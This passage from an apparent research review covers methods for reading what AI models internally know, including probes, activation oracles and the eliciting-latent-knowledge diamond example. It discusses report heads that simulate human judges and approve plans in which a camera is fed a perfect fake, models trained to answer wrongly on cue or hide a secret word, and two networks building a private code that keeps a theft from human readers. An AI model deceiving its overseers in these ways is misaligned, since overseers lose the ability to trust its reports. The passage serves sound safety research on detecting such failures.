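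Another simulation modelled a man with blindsight, who could often locate things in a part of his visual field where he was not aware of seeing anything. This time the second network received the differences between the first network's input and its reproduction of that input. With clear stimuli, the first network was right in 80% of trials, and 66% of the second network's bets were good, meaning high on a right answer or low on a wrong one. With noisy stimuli, the first network was still right in 78.5% of trials, but only 48.5% of the bets were good.

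With noisy stimuli, the networks bet high in only 31% of trials. The answer was right in 94% of those trials, compared with 72% of the trials in which they bet low. The bets therefore still carried information about which answers were right, although Pasquali and colleagues describe them as being at chance. The main problem was that the networks now bet high too rarely. A report head can thus appear to lack task knowledge because its threshold is off, even when it reads a useful signal.

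### When the probe does the work

A stop-gradient keeps the report head's training from adding knowledge to the backbone, but the head can still learn a lot on its own. If the backbone only stored the camera image, a large enough head could learn to recognise chairs from it. The head's correct answers would then be no evidence that the frozen network distinguished chairs from tables.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read the part of speech of each word from ELMo, an early language model. Then they made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random. "Dog" might always count as a preposition, whatever the sentence. Nothing in English grammar helps with such labels, so a probe can only memorise them word by word. The gap between accuracy on the real task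 and accuracy on the control is the probe's "selectivity":

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units could learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Accuracy can also mislead when comparing layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. They may do better on the first layer only because it makes individual words easier to identify.

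A high score on a control task may reflect what is in the model's internal state as well as the power of the probe. The task's random labels depend only on which word is being labeled, and a language model's internal state holds the word's identity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a prompted language model as the probe, and it scored 74.48% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures the effort needed to extract the labels, rather than accuracy alone.

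Researchers now design controls around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a chain of thought will recover the right answer when patched into the model. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. To test for this, the control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

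The reward-only agent serves as a partial control in the exploration experiment. The same decoder, trained on the same questions, extracted almost nothing from that agent's state, so it could not have produced SimCore's answers without SimCore's state. The decoder may still have computed part of the answers itself, for example by counting objects when the state encoded the objects but not their number.

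### Readable but unused

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present, and a network can carry information that makes no difference to its task.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using about 70,000 pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense could not help with these pairs because it never varied. A probe still read tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Its accuracy was 82.9% on the same kind of network trained on an equal number of pairs with mixed tenses.

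Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. With random initial vectors, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. Both were still above chance, and accuracy was almost the same whether or not tense varied in training.

In an artificial task, the network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. When the researchers shrank the network's state, accuracy on the task held steady while the probe's accuracy fell. Narrow backbones thus tend to discard irrelevant information, which fits the effect of width in Wu and colleagues' results.

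In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test whether a network uses a property by removing it from the internal state and checking whether the behaviour changes. For BERT's word predictions, they found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the predictions depended on it.

Removal tests can mislead in two ways. Behaviour may get worse because the removal damaged something else, and Ravichander and colleagues warn against taking such a drop as proof that the property matters. Behaviour may also stay the same because the network holds the property in a second place. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction from the internal state does not test whether the network needs it. The paper recommends training a fresh probe after the removal, which can show whether the property is gone.

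Das and colleagues did not run a removal test, such as erasing colour from $h_t$ and checking whether the agent still collected as much reward. SimCore explored better than the plain agent and also encoded the colours of objects, but the better exploration may have come from other things it learned, such as the layout of the room. Without such a test, the decoder's answers show what the agent had encoded about the room, but not how much of that information guided its movements.

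### Language models as readers

A probe or a small decoder answers only the kinds of question it was trained on. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) uses a whole language model instead. A target model is given a prompt such as "Be a pirate. What colour is the sky?" and its activations, the numbers that make up its internal state, are recorded. Another language model writes questions and answers about the target's behaviour, such as what its goal is ("To sail the Seven Seas"). A copy of the target then learns to answer these questions with the recorded activations inserted into its own processing. In part of the training data, the copy gets only the activations from the question about the sky, so that it can't simply copy the instruction.

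After training on about 17,000 examples, this reader could answer kinds of questions it had not been trained on. Given activations from a text that mentions LeBron James, it could name his sport. Across six types of fact, it beat linear probes by 32 percentage points on average and Patchscopes, a similar method that does not train the reader, by 38.

The reader's answer could instead come from its own knowledge. If it recovers only the name "LeBron James" from the activations, it can supply "basketball" itself, and its answer is then no evidence of what the target knows. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in three steps in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*

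In the first test, a language model answered each question from the original text, without the activations. With Llama 3, it got 64% right across the six types of fact, the same as the trained reader. With Ministral, it got 68%, against the reader's 61%. In the second test, one model learned to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and a second model answered from the reconstruction alone. The second model matched or beat the reader on several of the six types. So these benchmarks can't distinguish reading a model's knowledge from "text inversion", which means recovering the model's input and answering from that.

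The third step used facts that only the target knew. The researchers fine-tuned target models on biographies of made-up people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes. In one version, the attributes fitted the names, so a name could suggest a country, and the trained reader got 72% of the countries right. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target on the result, the reader got only 3% right. Its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it was guessing from the names. In the last version, the researchers invented the attributes themselves, and both the trained reader and Patchscopes scored zero on all six.

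The activations contained some information about the attributes even though the readers scored zero. In a follow-up with ten or fewer possible values per attribute, a linear probe averaged 25%, against 10% for guessing. The language-model readers still scored zero, even though the trained one had similar biographies in its training data. The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because it picks from a short list while the readers have to produce the word.

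### What newer readers recover

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) responded to this critique in *Activation Oracles* by training their readers, called "oracles", on a wider range of tasks. The roughly one million training examples combine the LatentQA data with yes-or-no questions about texts and a task in which the oracle predicts the words just before or after the ones whose activations it receives. The prediction task needs no human labels, so its training set can be expanded simply by adding more text.

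One test of the oracles used 20 models, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Given the activations over a whole prompt, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internal state. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original model, before any secret-word training.

On made-up biographies with shuffled attributes, the oracles for three open models got about 14% right, up from about 5% without training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, though the richer training made no clear difference for that model. The oracles had not been trained on the biographies, and the shuffled attributes could not be guessed from the names, so the gain over the untrained readers is hard to explain unless some of the answers came from the target's state. This partly answers the claim that readers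 express only their own knowledge. The hardest version of that claim remains open, because Karvonen and colleagues did not use invented attributes.

In the same experiment, the fine-tuned models gave the right attribute over 80% of the time when asked directly, but the oracles recovered only a fraction of this knowledge. Part of the problem may be the knowledge itself, since the models' accuracy fell almost to chance when the same questions were put in yes-or-no form. Timing may also matter, because the oracles read activations from the words "My name is" and a name, and a model may not retrieve that person's favourite food until a question calls for it. A report head reads what the network has computed so far, which may be much less than its weights could produce.

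Text inversion also makes progress hard to measure. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) scores readers on whether they recover the gist, details, names and numbers of the text the target was processing. This scoring detects invented details, but a reader could get a perfect score by reconstructing the input without revealing anything about what the target computed from it.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to avoid this problem. For their training data, a language model splits another model's chain of thought in two and writes questions about the second half that are hard to answer from the text of the first half but might be answerable from its activations. Together with activations from more layers and a few smaller changes, this raised the score on their new benchmark, AObench, from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The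 answers became more specific and contained fewer invented details, but the oracles still often make things up. Extra training on narrow tasks never made them outperform simple linear probes.

One of their tests bears directly on whether activations offer more than the text. The task was to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning and go back. The original oracle averaged 2.10 out of 5 with activations from the last 50 tokens (words or parts of words), better than the model itself did with the full text. It scored only 1.26 with activations from the last token alone.

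Bauer and colleagues also found that some oracles, like the over-cautious betting networks, could distinguish cases better than their accuracy suggested. When asked whether a model was flattering its user, the original oracle tended to say "No" regardless of the case, and its accuracy was 50%. But it gave "Yes" a relatively higher score when the model was flattering its user. Given one random case with flattery and one without, the oracle ranked them correctly 83% of the time.

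Repeated sampling helps users judge when to believe such a reader. In one of the researchers' tests on the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but they had to discard four cases in five. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating confidence on four oracles. When the possible answers were known in advance, having the oracle score each one worked best. For free-text answers, agreement among twenty samples was the best guide. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal on any of the four.

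## What the training signal for reports rewards

A report head with access to a network's task knowledge may still learn to report something else. Training rewards answers that match the labels, and people write the labels from what they can see. A head that predicts what people would write can therefore earn the same reward as a head that reports the network's knowledge.

### Two heads with the same score

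Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with their example of an AI that guards a diamond and has a predictor that computes what the camera will show. To train the report head, people watch videos of a weaker AI operating the vault and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The weaker AI sometimes tampers with the camera, but the tampering is obvious to anyone watching, so all the labels are correct.

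An honest translator answers from whatever part of the predictor's state represents the diamond. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and converts them into "in the room" or "in a thief's bag". A human simulator uses only the predicted video and the actions to infer what a person would believe after seeing them.

| What happens | What the video shows | Human label | Honest translator | Human simulator |
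|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief hangs a crooked photograph in front of the camera and takes the diamond | An obvious photograph | No | No | No |
| A thief feeds the camera a perfect fake and takes the diamond | The diamond | None (a person would say yes) | No | Yes |

Both heads match every label, so they have the same loss, and more labels of the same kind cannot separate them. They differ only where nobody can supply a label, as in the width example, where the report could ignore secret talks without increasing the loss. This difference matters most when people choose between plans by asking the report head about each one, because a human simulator approves any plan that ends with a convincing picture of the diamond.

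Christiano and colleagues think we can justifiably say a network knows about an event such as a theft, and not only about pictures, when it correctly predicts what follows from the event while its report denies the event. If the fake picture later tears, for example, a network that correctly predicts the torn picture must have represented the fake somehow. They also look for a feature of the network's computation that reliably tracks the event and thereby lowers the task loss, which is close to what task knowledge means here.

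### Which head training finds

The main argument for expecting training to produce honest reports is that honesty may be the simpler rule. In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano hopes that there is some simple way to translate an AI's model of the world into language, and that training will find it because it scores well. The translator needs only a rule for locating each human concept in the network's state, whereas the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason about the world, even to answer one question.

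This advantage can disappear as the predictor grows. Suppose the predictor represents a room only through low-level physics. A translator must then work up from fields to atoms, molecules, and bodies to report how many people are in the room. The complexity of a human simulator depends only on how people think, so the simulator may be the simpler head when the predictor is large enough.

Mistakes in the labels also favour the simulator. A rough model of training shows by how much. Suppose training picks the head with the lowest value of $e + \mu C$, where $e$ is the number of labels the head fails to match, $C$ is its complexity, and $\mu$ is the weight on simplicity. With perfect labels, $e$ is zero for both heads, and the simpler one wins. Now suppose people mislabel $m$ cases in a way that a model of people can predict. The simulator reproduces the mistakes and still has $e = 0$, while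 the translator has $e = m$. The translator wins only if

$$\mu \, (C_{\text{simulator}} - C_{\text{translator}}) > m$$

If people get 1% of 100,000 labels wrong, $m$ is 1,000. With a million labels of the same quality, $m$ rises to 10,000 while the left side stays the same, so collecting more labels makes honesty harder to learn. Random errors are less of a problem because neither head can predict them.

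*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger version of this. It calls an AI system robustly capable if the system earns the best possible score however its environment changes. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system simulates the evaluator, because honest answers would lose points.

Real training falls short of the best possible score, so reports can be more honest than the theorem allows. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels and avoided some, but not all, of the weaker model's mistakes. The paper suggests that a model can correct errors when the intended concept is already prominent in it, but tends to copy errors that follow a simple pattern, such as a preference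 for answers that agree with the user.

Christiano gives a further reason to worry about the shared backbone. If the task already requires predictions about people, the report head can reuse that machinery to predict what a judge would say, whereas it may have to build new machinery to put the network's own state into words. For example, prices depend on what investors believe, so modeling what a well-informed person would conclude from public news can help the trading network. The backbone may then contain both an estimate that a merger is coming and an estimate that most people do not expect one, and a report head could learn to answer from either.

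Sharing a backbone therefore makes both heads easier to learn. Which one gains more presumably depends on the task. An agent that explores an empty room, like the one Das and colleagues trained, doesn't need a model of people, so a simulator would have to learn one from the question labels alone. A language model is at the other extreme, because it is first trained to predict what people write.

Perfect labels would remove the advantage the simulator gets from reproducing the evaluator's mistakes, but training could still produce the simulator. Friedl and colleagues prove that this is possible if the evaluator is always right in training but sometimes wrong elsewhere, and the training method is indifferent between robustly capable systems. They don't show how likely it is. Their theorem also excludes any preference for simpler or faster solutions, and such a preference is the reason to hope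 that training would favor honesty. The proof assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so it leaves out the difficulty of translating a physical description into human concepts.

### Better labels and penalties for simulating people

Christiano and colleagues first tried to find labels that a human simulator would get wrong. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. The operator knows about tricks that the watchers miss, so a head that imitates the watchers would get some labels wrong. But training could produce a head that imitates an ideal watcher, one who checks for every software flaw a person could think of. This head would match the operator's labels and still miss a theft that exploits physics no person understands, such as an effect in the camera's transistors.

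AI assistants might teach people that physics. Christiano and colleagues answer that training assistants to explain everything the predictor has learned could take much more computation than training the predictor. Developers with only enough computation to train the predictor would then face thefts that neither they nor their assistants understood.

Christiano and colleagues next considered penalising computation. A simulator has to reason through the scene as a person would, while a translator may only need to look up something the predictor has already computed, so the penalty might favour honesty. It fails if looking things up in a huge predictor takes more computation than the person's reasoning does. They thought this idea had more promise than the others because a clever choice of training questions might make the person's reasoning take a lot of computation to imitate.

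Training could also penalise a head for reading the predictor's late results. The predictor presumably computes that a thief has taken the diamond before it computes what the camera will show, and only a simulator needs the camera image. However, what a person will believe is sometimes settled before the truth is. Suppose a thief tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering succeeds, people are certain to see nothing wrong, although the theft has not happened yet. A head that stops reading there and answers "the diamond is safe" receives a smaller penalty than an honest head, which has to read on to find out about the theft.

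Christiano and colleagues reject a remedy if they can describe one plausible network in which it fails. They chose this demanding standard because they want a method that works however training shapes the network, but the standard doesn't show how often such failures would occur. They were unsure which head ordinary training would find. In 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

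### Rewarding answers for carrying information

According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, many of the 197 proposals in a contest for new remedies started from the fact that a human simulator leaves out information. If two situations produce the same video, but a thief has taken the diamond in only one of them, the simulator gives the same answer for both, while the translator gives different answers. Training could therefore reward answers that vary with the predictor's state.

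A head can earn this reward by making up any story that fits the video, using details of the predictor's state as a random seed. Its answers then change whenever the state changes, but they have nothing to do with whether the diamond is there.

The reward may even favour the invented answers. Suppose it equals the entropy of the answers to "Is the diamond in the room?" among situations with the same video. A thief has taken the diamond in 10% of these situations, but a person watching would consider theft and safety equally likely. The honest answers have an entropy of

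$$-0.1 \log_2 0.1 - 0.9 \log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

A head that uses the state as a coin flip gives each answer half the time, which yields a full bit of information. Both heads can still match every label, because invented answers are needed only where people are unsure and give no label.

A more ambitious proposal rewards reports for being useful to a second network, which must perform some task, such as predicting what the camera will show, using only the report head's answers. In one version, the main predictor can access what the network has inferred about the scene only by querying the report head. If the head's answers omit the theft, the predictor cannot foresee that the fake picture will tear. The task loss would then push the head to report such information, which a shared backbone alone does not do.

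The weakness is that the two networks can develop a private code. "The diamond is there" and "there is the diamond" mean the same to a person, but the choice between them can carry one bit. The head can also encode information in its answers to questions that people cannot check. Ten such yes-or-no questions allow 1,024 messages, and the predictor can learn what each one means. It then gets everything it needs about the theft, while the person reading the answers learns nothing about it.

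Developers could restrict the head to short, fixed answers and penalise contradictions between them. This makes a code harder to build but may not prevent one, because the head could still encode information in a consistent story about things the video does not show, such as events on the far side of the Moon. Developers could leave out plainly irrelevant questions, but they most need to know whether someone tampered with the camera, and the video may not show that either. The Alignment Research Center thought this counterexample relied on a substantial extra assumption, that an efficient code of this kind exists, and gave prizes to proposals that only such a code could defeat.

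### Models that give wrong answers on cue

Christiano did not expect the simplest version of his proposed test with French text, which trains the model only on grammar and definitions, to produce accurate answers about tone. He expected better results if people who know no French also trained the model to give plausible answers about tone. That would rule out answers that miss the point of the question, leaving only truthful answers and convincing bluffs.

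In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. They trained each model on correct labels when the prompt contained the name Alice and on labels with a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In the addition set, for example, the labels for Bob mark a sum as true only if its first digit is one too high.

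They then trained linear probes on the internal states from Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. With Alice, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so the training labels fit both a probe that detects whether the statement is true and a probe that detects what the model is about to output. This resembles the choice between the honest translator and the human simulator, because in both cases the two candidates fit the training data and can be distinguished only on new cases.

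Probes on the middle layers mostly detected the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the difference between following Bob's errors and following the correct answers. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true case above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained on Bob's labels scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels with Alice scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, closing about 75% of the gap between them.

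Probes on later layers were less reliable and sometimes followed the model's output. A report head attached near the end of a network may therefore learn something different from one attached in the middle, even when trained on the same labels. For Mistral 7B, varying the prompt wording also reduced the average share of the gap the probes recovered, from 63% to 41%.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong answers without recovering the right ones. They recorded the normal range of the probes' outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions and flagged cases outside it. With the best probes, this method separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average score of 0.95.

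These results are encouraging for the honest translator, but the experiment made honesty easier than it would be in the diamond case. The researchers had trained the same model to give correct answers to Alice, which directly encouraged it to represent the truth in a readable form. The probes were also linear, so they had little capacity to compute what a person would believe. A report head large enough to answer in sentences could compute this.

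### From easy questions to unfamiliar ones

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, used 69 pairs of datasets to test how training on one kind of question carries over to another. They fine-tuned reward models to predict which of two responses better follows an instruction. To separate missing knowledge from a failure to express it, they measured "elicitation", a model's accuracy on the new questions divided by the accuracy it could reach after training directly on those questions.

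A model with 30 billion parameters, trained only to judge Python programs, reached 87% elicitation on questions about US history. But it often failed on questions that Clymer and colleagues designed to show what it had learned. For example, given an instruction not to answer in capitals and a promise of $100 for disobeying, it could prefer the response in capitals.

They compared the reward model with a rule that picks whichever response the pretrained language model assigned a higher probability. On the new questions, the reward model agreed with this rule 70% of the time and with the correct answer 66% of the time. It had apparently learned to favour text that resembles what people write on the internet, and such text usually also follows instructions. Larger models, up to 30 billion parameters, did better on questions that were merely unfamiliar but not on those designed to expose such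 shortcuts.

Clymer and colleagues then combined 15 of the hardest shifts into a benchmark and compared methods by how far they improved on that simple rule. Ordinary fine-tuning with an adapter gained 4 percentage points, and the best method, which reads a direction from the model's internal state, gained 12. Matching the models' full ability would have required a gain of about 48 points. On six of the 15 shifts, even the best method was close to guessing or worse.

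The benchmark is weaker evidence about human simulators in particular. People can answer all its questions, so a head that imitated a careful human judge would score perfectly. It does show that correct labels on clear cases often teach a rule other than the intended one. There are more than two candidate rules, and training may find a mixture of habits from pretraining rather than honesty or a clean model of the judge.

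### Training without human labels

If training on human labels can teach a network to imitate people, one response is to train without them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On a task where pretrained models outperform people, this method reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on the true labels. Human annotators got about 60%, so at least in this case, the model could report more than people could have taught it.

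The method finds whatever distinction the model already represents strongly, whether or not that distinction is truth. In a test designed to make it fail, the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun. The method could not find this preference because it had little to do with how the model represents quality. The more worrying case for reports is a question about the truth where the model represents some other distinction more strongly.

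Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) created such cases in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested methods that use no labels and methods that train a probe on easy labelled questions (here, comparisons of numbers) and apply it to hard ones. In one dataset, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Irrelevant punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2, so the methods seem to have been especially sensitive to the character's opinion.

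The effect was stronger with political statements. When Canavan and colleagues asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all methods gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Combining several probes, or adding easy labelled questions to a label-free method, helped only in some cases.

Real training data may also contain few examples of what people most want to hear about. To simulate this, Canavan and colleagues trained on sequences of computer commands, 99% or 100% of which were safe, then tested whether the methods could pick out malicious ones. On the ranking scale used for the quirky models, only the probe trained on easy number comparisons scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

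The results weaken the hope that reports will express the truth by default, because a person's stated opinion can be easier to find. However, they come from prompts and linear probes on pretrained models, not from fully fine-tuned report heads. The experiments also used features that were expected to compete with the truth, so they do not show how common such competition is in practice.

### Telling the network who is grading

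Harris and colleagues kept the flawed feedback but told the model how flawed it was. During training, each prompt included a description of the evaluator. When the model is used, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training. They hope the model learns to answer as the described evaluator would want, and then uses its knowledge of what an ideal evaluator would reward to answer truthfully.

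The experiment used one-digit sums. A user proposes an answer, and the model must output whether it is correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earns a reward of 1, while accepting it earns $s$, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that represents how easily the evaluator is misled. Without a description of the evaluator, the trained model accepted wrong answers 47.9% of the time. When the descriptions in training matched the evaluator and the model was told after training that the evaluator was strict, the rate fell to 21.6%. Randomly shuffled descriptions had no effect.

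The average combines two different outcomes. Of nine training runs that differed only in their random seed, six learned to respond strongly to the description, and three kept accepting wrong answers. The kind of report therefore depended on chance, even with the same data and backbone.

The rewards also made the test easier than the diamond case. Whenever $s$ was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned a higher reward than accepting it, so training already included evaluators who rewarded honesty. Describing an even stricter evaluator required only a small extension of that pattern. In the diamond case, no evaluator in training can reward the right answer about a perfect fake.

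Another of their experiments comes closer to that situation. They trained a model only on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for an unbiased one. Even-handedness was 64.8% with the labels and 49.8% without them, although none of the training articles was unbiased. The original model, with no slanted training, scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented only part of the loss.

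## Reports that appear without report training

The methods in the last section all train the reports themselves. With a language model, developers can run a simpler experiment by training it on the task alone and then asking what it has learned. The model then has no report labels whose mistakes it could imitate. But this training doesn't reward accurate reports either, and Wu and colleagues' no-transfer result shows that a network can learn one output without improving another.

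### Preferences learned only from choices

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran this experiment on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth, who is buying a condo, and Thor, who is buying a refrigerator. Each decision-maker compares options on five attributes, each with a random weight between −100 and 100. A weight of −80 on ceiling height, for example, means Macbeth strongly prefers low ceilings.

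The researchers fine-tuned the models on 50 choices per character, in each of which the chosen option had the higher weighted total. The weights never appeared in the training data, and the models could not have inferred them from common sense, since a character such as Macbeth was as likely to prefer a small condo as a large one.

To measure what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices for each character and used logistic regression to find the weights that best predicted those choices. These learned weights correlated with the target weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The researchers then asked the models, in contexts that contained no earlier choices, how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

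| Correlation of reported weights with learned weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The last row comes from a second round of fine-tuning, in which the models saw the correct weights for half of the characters. The researchers tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. This training also improved reports about 100 new characters, for whom the models chose according to their own ideas of what each character would like. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation researchers have found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

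The reports were fairly accurate, but this does not establish that they were grounded. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected, since training on choices may separately have disposed them to give the right weights. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) credit the experiment with strong controls against guessing from the prompt, but note that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge. A model could also have learned "Macbeth likes low ceilings" as a fact about Macbeth. If it used that fact both to choose and to answer, its reports would be grounded even though it never inspected its own decision-making.

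The gain from training on reports is also hard to interpret. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to report how active one of its own neurons was at a given word. After ordinary training, its reports closely matched the neuron's natural values. But when the researchers replaced the value while the model was running, reports on neurons in late layers followed the new value no better than chance unless the word was at the end of the text. The model had learned to estimate the neuron's activity from other information that usually accompanies it.

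When Tang and colleagues included replaced values in training, the reports followed the neuron much better. They also became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali. A preference is much harder to replace precisely than one neuron's value, so nobody has run the same test on Macbeth's weights. Until someone does, the rise from 0.54 to 0.74 could mean that the model reads its preferences better or that it estimates them better in some other way.

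### Accurate reports that arrive late

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models from the Qwen3 family, which allowed them to look inside. They trained adapters on the choices of 100 characters with five attributes each, and never on reports. A character chooses the option $x$ with the higher value of

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \, \frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}$$

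where $p_i$ is the target weight on attribute $i$, $x_i$ is the option's value on that attribute, and $a_i^{\min}$ and $a_i^{\max}$ are the ends of its range. Dividing by the range puts miles and decibels on the same scale.

Each character has three lists of weights. The target weights $p$ generated the training choices. The behavioural weights $\hat{p}$ come from a logistic regression on 16 of the model's own choices, and the reported weights $\tilde{p}$ are the average of 24 reports. Decision performance is the correlation between $\hat{p}$ and $p$. Report accuracy is the correlation between $\hat{p}$ and $\tilde{p}$, so a model that learned the wrong preferences but described them correctly would still count as accurate.

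Suppose the researchers give Prometheus an unusual taste in hotels. He likes noise and wants to be far from the centre:

| Attribute | Target | Behavioural | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre | 100 | 100 | 90 | −70 |
| Room size | −60 | −50 | −70 | 50 |
| Guest rating | 40 | 50 | 30 | 90 |
| Noise | 80 | 70 | 60 | −60 |
| Age of the building | −20 | −20 | 0 | −30 |

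Decision performance here is 0.99. Report A has an accuracy of 0.97. Report B describes what most travellers want, and its accuracy is −0.45.

In the main run, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made accurate choices long before it gave accurate reports. At step 1,000 of training, decision performance was already 0.82, but report accuracy was only 0.25. By step 3,000, decision performance had risen slightly to 0.92, while report accuracy had risen to 0.83, a large gain that the choices alone would not have revealed.

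No training example contained a report, but reports did influence which run the researchers studied. They tried 15 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best average of decision performance and report accuracy at step 2,000. With their original settings, the same model's report accuracy only began to recover to the moderate level it had before fine-tuning, when common sense presumably shaped both its choices and its reports. Developers who can check some reports could select a run the same way. Without checking any, they would not know whether their model resembled the one at step 1,000 or the one at step 3,000.

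Smaller Qwen3 models, down to 0.6 billion parameters, also learned to choose well, with decision performance around 0.9, but their reports did not recover. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, report accuracy was noticeably negative. Common-sense answers like Report B do not easily explain the negative accuracy, because the weights are random and such answers should agree with a character's taste about as often as they contradict it. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation.

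In Google's Gemma 4 models, accurate reports again appeared only in the larger of the two sizes tested, at 31 billion parameters, and only in some runs. But in those runs, reports improved at the same time as choices. In the other runs with good choices, report accuracy stayed at or below 0.3.

The results above all come from models answering without a chain of thought. When the researchers let Qwen3-32B reason before answering, its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training, without the early collapse. This was a single run, but it suggests that the model already had the preferences at step 1,000 and could not report them when it had to answer immediately. When it reasoned first, it may have worked out how the character would choose and inferred the weights from those choices.

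### Where the preferences sit in the network

To find out what changed between steps 1,000 and 3,000, the researchers removed the adapter's contribution layer by layer, first from the bottom of the 64-layer model up and then from the top down. They measured how well choices and reports still matched the target weights. In the later version, the effects appeared five to six layers earlier, so the preferences had apparently moved closer to the input.

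Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the preferences are reportable because they enter the network early. A language model already has machinery for putting information into words, but this machinery can use the preferences only if they enter early enough. The model can presumably use information that enters later to choose between A and B.

They tested this idea on the 14-billion-parameter model, which could not report its preferences after they trained all 40 of its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the reports became much more accurate, and decision performance was still at least 0.75. Training only later layers did not help, so the improvement did not come simply from training fewer weights. Report accuracy was about zero with the first 20 or more layers frozen, and negative with the first 5 to 15 frozen. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of checkpoints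 because the researchers controlled which layers were trained.

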